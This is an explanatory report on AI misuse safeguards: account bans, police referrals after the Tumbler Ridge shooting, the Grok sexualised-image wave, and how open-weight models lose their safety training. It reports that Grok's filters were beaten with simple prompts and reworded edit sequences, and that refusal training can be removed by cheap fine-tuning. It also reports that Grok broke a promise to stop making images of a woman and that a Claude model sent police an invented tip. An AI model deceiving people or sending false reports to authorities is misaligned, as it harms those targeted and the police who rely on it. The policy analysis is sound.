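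This admission shows how much depended on the threshold, since the software and the reviewers had both picked out the right person and a different rule would have sent the case to the police. A provider that changes its rule also has to decide what to do with old cases. O'Leary's letter mentions no review of the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the stricter test. Such a review would take time and require keeping records on banned users for longer, but it might find people the new rule was meant to catch.

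A referral might not have prevented the shooting, depending on what the police already knew, what they found and what the law allowed them to do. The ban was even less likely to prevent it, because someone can carry out a shooting without ChatGPT. For violence of this kind, closing an account mainly protects the provider's service from further misuse, and someone outside the company has to act to protect other people.

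O'Leary wrote the letter two days after Canadian ministers met OpenAI to discuss the case. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the thresholds that OpenAI's software uses to detect possible violence. OpenAI also agreed to work with the government and outside experts on its criteria for referrals.

On 2 September 2026, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the company knew the suspect was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI says it had not identified credible and imminent planning. Victims' families had already filed seven suits. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting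 survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Later that month, British Columbia also sued OpenAI, for failing to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If the courts decide that a provider must warn the police in such cases, other companies will have a strong incentive to report more users, and they may report many harmless people to avoid being sued for missing a dangerous one.

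### What the published figures count

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans, reproduces Anthropic's appeal figures for that earlier period.

| Anthropic accounts | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
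|---|---|---|
| Banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold, but Anthropic may have had more users, more abuse or better detection, or it may have enforced a rule more strictly. It also bans people for reasons that have little to do with dangerous requests, such as opening an account from an unsupported location, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The total counts a student who signs up from the wrong country the same as a spy who breaks into a ministry, so it doesn't show how much more harm the company prevented.

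One person can also account for many bans. For example, the resellers who helped Chinese laboratories copy Claude replaced the accounts that Anthropic closed. A provider that closes ten accounts belonging to the same person records ten bans, even though it has stopped that person less effectively than if the first ban had worked.

The totals also leave out timing. Anthropic banned the Chinese espionage group's accounts after its attacks had begun, but those bans count the same as one that stops an attack before it starts. A provider could give a much better idea of its success by publishing how long serious misuse lasted before detection, how often banned users returned, and how many cases it found only after someone had been harmed.

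Comparisons between companies are difficult too. OpenAI's reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act count enforcement actions, and the company may take several over one piece of content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* adds that warnings are recorded as suspensions, so assuming that every suspension cut off a user's access would overstate how harsh the enforcement was.

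Both companies publish the number of referrals they make of one kind, their reports of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 such reports, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic made 15,079, of which 12,614 came from hash-matching. These reports usually concern a file that matches known illegal material, so they involve much less guesswork than predicting that someone will commit violence. Neither company states on its transparency page how many users it referred to the police over planned violence, or how many of those referrals proved justified. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's more flexible rule is working well.

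### Stored conversations

Account enforcement depends on records that can be very personal. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers, and a stored conversation can leak or reach someone they never expected to read it.

Governments can also ask AI companies for users' data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' data and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 requests, nearly twice as many. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they are growing, and the people affected may not have misused the model.

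Providers can reduce the loss of privacy. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and makes them work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. Clifford suggests that software could report broad patterns of misuse without employees reading individuals' data. Such reports could warn a provider that, for example, a new kind of fraud is spreading. They are less useful for deciding whether to ban a particular person, because someone then has to identify the account and check what its owner did.

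Deleting records sooner also helps, but makes it harder to recognise people who come back after a ban. Eight months passed between the Tumbler Ridge ban and the shooting. To recognise a banned user after that long, a provider must keep some identifying information about someone who is no longer its customer. It could limit the intrusion by keeping only the evidence for the ban and the details it needs to recognise the person.

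### Wrongful bans

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of the total for that period. This is a poor estimate of the error rate because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Some of the others knew they had broken the rules, while others may have opened a new account, moved to a competitor or assumed that nobody would listen.

The share of appeals that succeeded also rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them. It could distinguish the two by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

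A mistaken ban can cause someone who relies on a model at work to miss deadlines and lose projects. Anthropic limits the damage by letting people with banned consumer accounts sign in to export their data and file an appeal. No AI Lockout argues that users also need a genuine review and a clear reason for the decision, and that people with a large public following can sometimes get a second look that others cannot. A provider may have to withhold some details so that attackers don't learn how it caught them. It can usually still give the approximate date and name the rule it believes the user broke, which would give an innocent person a specific claim to dispute.

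### Unwanted police visits

A mistaken referral to the police can do more damage than a mistaken ban. Officers may arrive at the home of someone who was writing a thriller or describing an angry fantasy, and the visit could be dangerous if that person is in a mental health crisis. Fear of a visit may also stop people from talking about violent thoughts when a conversation could have calmed them or led them to professional help.

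Because attackers are so rare, a slightly looser rule for referring users to the police can produce many more mistaken referrals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a provider's 100 million users are planning an attack. A strict rule that refers 80 of them and one in every 100,000 harmless users would produce about 1,000 mistaken referrals. A looser rule that refers 90 of them and one in every 10,000 harmless users would produce about 10,000. The looser rule finds 10 more attackers but makes about 9,000 more mistaken referrals. That may be worthwhile if the police can assess cases quietly before they visit anyone, but it could backfire if the real threats are lost among the false alarms.

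Human review is the main protection against such mistakes, and there is a good case for keeping it even as detection software improves. Bot Mutiny also reported that one of Anthropic's Claude models, during a test, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the mistake "unacceptable". The incident shows that a model can give police false information when no person checks its messages first, although the tip did not come from Anthropic's enforcement procedure.

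### Researchers who look like attackers

Safety researchers face a particular risk of losing their accounts, because testing a safeguard means trying to get past it. For instance, a reviewer who saw only the openly harmful prompts that Weidener and colleagues used would have good reason to suspect the account's owner. A ban could interrupt a study, and the threat of one could discourage researchers from testing the most dangerous subjects, where independent evidence is most valuable.

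Providers already make room for some legitimate work that their rules might otherwise block. OpenAI's special access programme offers a less restricted service for beneficial work in the life sciences. Anthropic pays outside testers to attack its classifiers, so they have permission to make requests that might otherwise lead to a ban. These arrangements are less suitable for a researcher who wants to test a company's safeguards without seeking its approval, especially if the results may embarrass the company.

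A provider could let researchers register an account before they start testing its models, and it could promise not to ban them for tests that follow published rules. Registering early is better evidence of good faith than an explanation after a ban. Attackers might register too, so the provider would still need to watch these accounts and keep its strictest model restrictions. An independent body could handle the registrations, which would make it harder for a provider to turn away its critics.

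## Outputs that are harmful in anyone's hands

A provider can reasonably answer questions from a user it knows is a virologist that it would refuse from a stranger, but no credential would justify making a sexual image of a child. The image itself is harmful, whoever asks for it, so even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to make it.

Sexual images of real adults are less simple, because whether they are abusive depends on whether the person pictured has consented. That person is usually not the user, so the provider cannot establish consent by checking the user's passport or payment card. A user might be editing a photograph of themselves, but the provider would have to match the face to the account holder to confirm this.

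The harm from a dual-use request depends on what the user does with the answer, but when a model undresses someone in a photograph without their consent, much of the harm has happened by the time the image is finished, and sharing it adds more. Blocking these edits for everyone also does fairly little harm to legitimate users. Someone may be unable to see how they would look in a swimsuit, and a clothing shop may need a different tool, but hardly anyone has a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph.

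In January 2026 the social network X tried both kinds of safeguard within a week. It first limited who could edit images with the chatbot Grok, then limited what Grok would produce for anyone.

### How the Grok images spread

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and owns X, where Grok has a public account. A user can reply to someone's photograph, tag the account and ask for a change, and the account posts the altered picture publicly.

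AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, traces the problem to August 2025, when xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website. Users on X asked Grok's public account to put women in bikinis, and these requests grew through December. On 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs. The requests had started before then, so the feature made an existing form of abuse easier.

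On 31 December Musk shared a picture he had made with Grok, showing himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked, so users did not need a jailbreak. Gold reported in *After 'Digital Undressing' Criticism, Elon Musk's Grok Limits Some Image Generation* that Musk had expressed frustration with Grok's image restrictions at a company meeting in the preceding weeks, and that three key members of xAI's safety team had left. Objecting to the images did not reliably stop them. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, said in a clip shown in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*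 that Grok had promised to stop making pictures of her and then produced more explicit ones.

### Four estimates of the scale

Researchers and journalists measured the images in different ways. AI Forensics took a sample unfiltered by content and calculated the share that showed people in little clothing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, counted images for a single day. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times classified a sample and used it to estimate a total, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit.

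| Who counted | What they examined | How they classified it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of images, and 81% of the people in them were women |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours of the account's posts in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour, or 85% of Grok's images |
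| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; people then checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million images of women over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images from about 11 days | AI-assisted search for sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million images of men, women and children |

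The two totals differ partly because The New York Times counted only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted men and children. The Center also treated any swimwear as sexual, so its total may include pictures that the subject wanted, such as Musk's own. Neither method could establish whether the subjects had consented, but AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that most users were not editing pictures of themselves.

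The estimate for children is the least certain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports a figure of 23,338, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate calculated from 101 images in its sample. With so few images, chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000, and it is easy to misjudge a person's age from an altered picture. Even the lower figure is a grave failure for a product that produced such images in response to a plain request.

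### The limit to paying subscribers

Musk first responded by writing on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X restricted the image tools of Grok's public account to paying subscribers.

X argued that payment would make users accountable. The journalist Mahima Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, described the aim as preventing abuse by anonymous users. Subscribers give X their payment details, which could help the company or the police identify them.

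*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, makes a fuller case for this. CIR studied about 1,600 requests from one hour on 7 January and found that a few prolific users accounted for a substantial share of the abuse. Even without payment records, it found at least a partial location for 16 of the 20 most active accounts. A banned subscriber would also need new billing details to come back. CIR acknowledges that X accepts cryptocurrency, which can hide who is paying, and that a paywall without other safeguards just charges users for access to the same abuse.

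Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also objected that the paywall acts only after someone has made an image and does not limit the model. St. Clair said many of the accounts targeting her were already paid and verified. The British prime minister's spokesperson said X had turned making unlawful images into "a premium service".

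The paywall reduced the number of images. Conger and colleagues described the reduction as significant, and The Hill's *Musk’s Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* reported a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes on the first day. Neither gave a figure, but AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the account's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users carried on at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the total would have fallen by about 78%. The real fall was probably smaller, because some people would have paid to continue.

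That estimate covers only the public account. Gold found that any X user could still press an "edit image" button on a picture, and that Grok's separate app and website still made images for free. CIR found that the website did not require a login. One of its staff used the site, without giving any identification, to edit a childhood photograph of themselves so that it showed them in a bikini. An abuser could therefore stay anonymous by avoiding the one route for which X had started charging.

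Some abusers preferred to work in private anyway. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes one who complained that public requests would ruin Grok for making such images and belonged in private groups. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, found that people had used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

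### The block for all users

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block applied to everyone, including subscribers. X also said that, in places where such images are illegal, it would stop all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear with Grok on X.

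AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January, the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10%. A paywall would lower this share only if free users asked for such images more often than subscribers did, so a limit on the output is a likelier explanation. But the share fell at about the same time as X announced the block, too early for the block to explain the whole fall unless X introduced it before announcing it. X may also have made other changes first.

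Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Huo (2026) reported for NPR that paying users in some countries could still undress people in private chats with Grok on X. On 15 January Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that free users could still alter pictures with the edit button. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how a reporter for The Verge tested Grok on X, in the app and on the website, and got it to undress him in photographs.

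In the most systematic test, nine Reuters reporters asked the Grok chatbot for sexualised images based on clothed photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not consented (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January, including 31 where the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and with 29 of 43 in late January.

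The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the test was too small to show whether Grok had improved. The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, so an image model does not have to comply as Grok did. CIR adds that more than half of the requests in its sample used similar or repeated phrases, so even a simple filter could have stopped many of them.

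Some determined users continued to get around the filter. NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI under fire* reported that an NBC News review in April found dozens of sexualised images of real people that users had posted on X during the previous month. Users had found wordings and sequences of edits that got past the safeguards. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images were still on Grok's website and that the company removed them after journalists asked. These reports don't give a count to compare with January's millions, but they describe a much smaller public problem.

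The paywall probably reduced how many images the public account made, and limits on the output probably explain most of the drop in the share of those images that were sexualised. Both left large gaps because xAI did not apply them to every version of Grok. An output that is harmful in anyone's hands needs the same restriction on the account, the button, the app and the website, or users will move to whichever is most permissive.

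### Laws against users, platforms and tools

Governments can punish the person who makes or shares an image, require platforms to deal with it, or restrict the tool.

Criminal law mostly targets the person. In Britain it is a crime to share an AI-generated intimate image of someone without their consent. CIR points out that this covers images that show a person's breasts or buttocks through underwear or wet clothing, the most common kind in its sample. Making the image can also be a crime, and TechSpot reports that X said it was blocking such edits in Britain to comply with that law. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* describes the American Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish real or computer-generated intimate images of people without their consent. The Act less clearly covers a bikini picture, since its definition of an intimate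 image centres on nudity and sexual acts.

The European Union's directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who make a fake sexual image of someone and then make it widely accessible. AI Forensics objects to the requirement that the image be widely accessible, because it leaves out people who make such an image and show it to only a few others. It also wants the law to cover images that are not sexually explicit, such as one altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

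These laws can deter people who expect the police to find them, but they are poorly suited to a tool that makes thousands of images an hour for users around the world. The 16 accounts that CIR could locate were spread over at least ten countries, and police would need to investigate each user separately.

Laws that bind platforms can deal with many images at once. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person pictured. This helps victims, but they have to find the image first, and other people may already have copied it. British and EU law also require large platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, which could include changing a feature before anyone misuses it.

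The British regulator Ofcom opened a case against X under these rules on 12 January. A company that breaks them can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is higher. But MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported that the law limits Ofcom's power to investigate images made by a standalone chatbot. Ofcom could investigate whether X had allowed the pictures to spread, but its case did not include xAI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom planned to use its own accounts and devices to test Grok on X in February and March. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on handling complaints.

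EU law had a similar gap. According to AI Forensics, the Digital Services Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and app. The AI Act covered the model but did not govern what a general-purpose model could produce. Its duty to make synthetic content detectable had not yet taken effect in January 2026. xAI had signed a voluntary EU code that commits it to identifying risks from child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images.

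The most direct approach is to restrict the tool itself. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. This stopped ordinary access to every version of Grok, including for harmless uses. A ban makes more sense for an app built only to undress people, since such an app has almost no legitimate use. For a general chatbot, a law could instead require the provider to remove the harmful function and leave the rest available.

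American law leaves open how far a company is responsible for what its tool makes. A rule known as Section 230 protects online services from liability for content their users create. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Fortune that Grok was different because the platform itself was generating the images. Pfefferkorn thought the laws on child sexual abuse material posed the greatest legal risk to the company.

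The table gives the position in each place, with dates where a case or bill was still moving.

| | Person who makes or shares the image | Platform that carries it | Tool that makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Publishing is a federal crime. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the makers, and sent it to the House. | Platforms have had to remove reported images within 48 hours since May 2026. | California opened an investigation of xAI in January 2026. |
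| **United Kingdom** | Making and sharing can both be crimes. | Ofcom's case against X was still open in October 2026. Ofcom announced stronger rules on child abuse images in November. | Ofcom's case excludes xAI and images made by standalone chatbots. |
| **European Union** | Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law. | The European Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026. | In January 2026 the AI Act did not govern a general-purpose model's outputs. |

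The Decoder reported that the Senate's vote on the DEFIANCE Act was unanimous. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) set out the November rules.

A platform's duties begin when an image reaches its service, so they do not cover a picture that someone makes with an image model on a home computer and never uploads. The law has to act against the person who made it or whoever supplied the tool.

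## Models that anyone can download

Someone who downloads an image model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on a home computer without a provider, so the developer has no account to check, watch or ban. The user can also run the model without its classifiers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic sexual images of children. People have also altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

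A downloaded model includes its refusal training, but users can remove it by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The developer's safety tests of the released version therefore don't apply to the altered versions that people pass on.

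Some attackers will not need to alter the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, published the paper, but anyone can download the model and run a similar test.

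A developer also cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. They suggest releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can see how people use it and change its plans before releasing the weights. Moonshot AI left only a few weeks for this when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November.

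### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the one restriction that still works well after people download the model, because a model cannot reveal facts it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

Both filters used a list of key terms that a language model extracted from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Any training document that contained at least two of these terms counted as suspect. The stricter filter removed every suspect document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final stage. The milder filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed suspect documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much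 computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that a model could guess from the answers alone. On a harder version, in which the model rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

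The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about the subjects that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much as models withstood when their developers had added protections after training.

Even so, the attack was cheap, at an estimated $50 or so of computing per run (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They think finding good training material is harder. The material they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to produce, and real instructions for making weapons should be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects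 best where the removed knowledge is also hard to find elsewhere.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict missing parts of protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. The two largest models became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with almost no loss on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the omitted sequences restored the lost abilities almost completely, for at most about $80 of computing. Public databases contain many such sequences, so attackers would need to collect little data themselves.

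Filtering also fails when the user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. A method called *circuit breaking*, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented models from using the abstracts in this way. But none of the defences tested worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. An AI agent that can search the web could find such material itself, although a user with the same search tool often could too.

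On a hosted model, this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter the model for everyone and connect it to a library of the missing knowledge only for trusted users. An impostor would then have to get past the provider's checks, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model lacks.

Filtering is less promising for other kinds of misuse. Removing offensive text does not reliably stop a model from being offensive, probably because being offensive takes no specialised knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so removing it could make the model a much worse programming assistant. Results in biology vary. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and suggest that success may depend on the details of the method.

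Filtering training data can also be used for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filtering can keep a model from learning about historical events or political viewpoints. Someone who filtered a widely used public dataset could affect other developers' models without those developers knowing.

### Removing knowledge after training

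*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. It takes less computation than filtering, because the developer does not have to retrain the model, and it can address dangers discovered late. But it tends to make knowledge harder to reach without erasing it, so a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, and even harmless fine-tuning can do this. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

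Two studies from 2026 tried to improve on filtering whole documents. Both used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens. An article about growing vegetables in water might lose only its sentence on food poisoning, so the model still learns the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the result was equivalent to using about one-thirtieth of the computing power, a much weaker effect.

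Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it did not refuse noticeably more questions on other subjects. For this kind of filtering, the result contradicts some researchers' earlier worry that a model must understand a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

Normal training adjusts a model to predict text better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) followed every 50 normal steps with one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

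| Method | When the developer applies it | Text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | Before training | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing whole documents, then unlearning | Before and after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing individual tokens | Before training | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing whole documents and suppressing medical knowledge | Before and during training | 2.09 million tokens |

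With suppression, the attack was about 20 times longer than with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with the size of the model. But 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text, equivalent to a few hundred research papers. These models are also tiny compared with the leading open-weight ones, so it is unclear how much the method would protect a model that people would want to misuse.

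### How much time a hosted restriction buys

Restricting a hosted model delays a skilled attacker only until an open-weight model catches up. How long that takes depends on the capability in question and how it is measured.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. In May, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months.

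These figures may make open-weight models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is longer in cybersecurity than Raschka's general figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the two models on three simulated networks. The open-weight Kimi matched Claude, a closed model from June, about five months later, although neither completed the hardest network. In July AISI had estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

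A provider that restricts a new hacking ability can therefore expect to delay skilled attackers by about half a year. Defenders can do a lot of good in that time. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who received Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the roughly five months before attackers could get similar abilities from GLM-5.3.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. So defenders with early access have to distribute fixes quickly as well as write them.

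A delay of a few months helps less in biology than in software. Software companies can send out an update, but people have no comparable way to become immune to a new virus within weeks. A delay is still useful if governments and suppliers use it to make dangerous materials harder to obtain.

### Checks on hosting, computing power and DNA

Other companies can still control some of what people do with an open-weight model. Many people find weights on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, which can refuse to carry versions made for abuse or require users to register. It can also restrict access to the data that an attacker needs for fine-tuning. For example, people have to apply for access to the biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used. These measures make harmful models and data harder to find, but they do not affect copies that people have already saved or shared elsewhere.

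The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so many users have to rent machines. The company renting them can check who is paying and close an account after a complaint. It usually has little reason to inspect what a customer runs, and a small fine-tuning job looks much like any other. O'Brien and colleagues ran their four attacks in about 17 hours on two chips, far below the scale that Microsoft's proposed customer checks would cover.

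Controls on computing power have more effect on the companies that train the models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), an American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had used such data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If so, restrictions on hosted models would stay effective for longer, unless developers elsewhere published equally strong models. The rule does not affect models that people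 have already downloaded.

Someone who wants to turn a biological design into a real organism also needs physical materials. Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. The Frontier Model Forum describes how these companies can compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and verify the customer's identity, institution and research purpose.

When a DNA supplier checks both the sequence and the customer, each check makes up for a weakness in the other. If the supplier checked only the sequence, it would have to refuse vaccine laboratories along with impostors. If it checked only the customer, it could send dangerous DNA to a criminal using a respected laboratory's account. The supplier also knows exactly what it is supplying, while an AI provider often has to guess what a user will do with an answer. The checks work the same way whether the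 design came from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

Screening can miss a dangerous sequence that is not in the databases, or a customer who uses stolen credentials or a shell company. When the Frontier Model Forum wrote its guide, the law did not require screening, and some companies did not do it. An attacker needs to find only one such company, so screening by most of the industry protects the public much less than screening by all of it. Makers of specialised laboratory equipment can also check their customers. Checks by suppliers have no close equivalent in cybersecurity, because a hacker needs no physical materials.

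### Whether to publish the weights

Open release has large benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model that runs on their phones to identify cassava diseases, even where there is no signal. Companies that sell access to hosted models have little reason to serve the broadcaster, and a hosted model would not work for the farmers in places without a signal.

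Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, found that the best open-weight model came within three points of the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. An organisation with its own copy can keep confidential records on its own machines, and no provider can cut it off through a mistaken ban or a change of terms. This independence is valuable when a few companies control the strongest hosted models.

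Open weights also help researchers. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Much of the work on filtering and unlearning depends on open weights too, because researchers have to fine-tune a model to test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning.

Toh and Jain accept these benefits but argue that most of them do not require the most capable models. They propose open weights for models meant for learning, identity checks that tighten as research models become more powerful, and no public weights for frontier models. A student or a cassava farmer would lose little, but a safety researcher would lose more because dangerous abilities appear first in the strongest models.

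The proposal would also need wide international support. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have left the strongest open-weight models available, because they are Chinese, and removed American alternatives that some users trust more.

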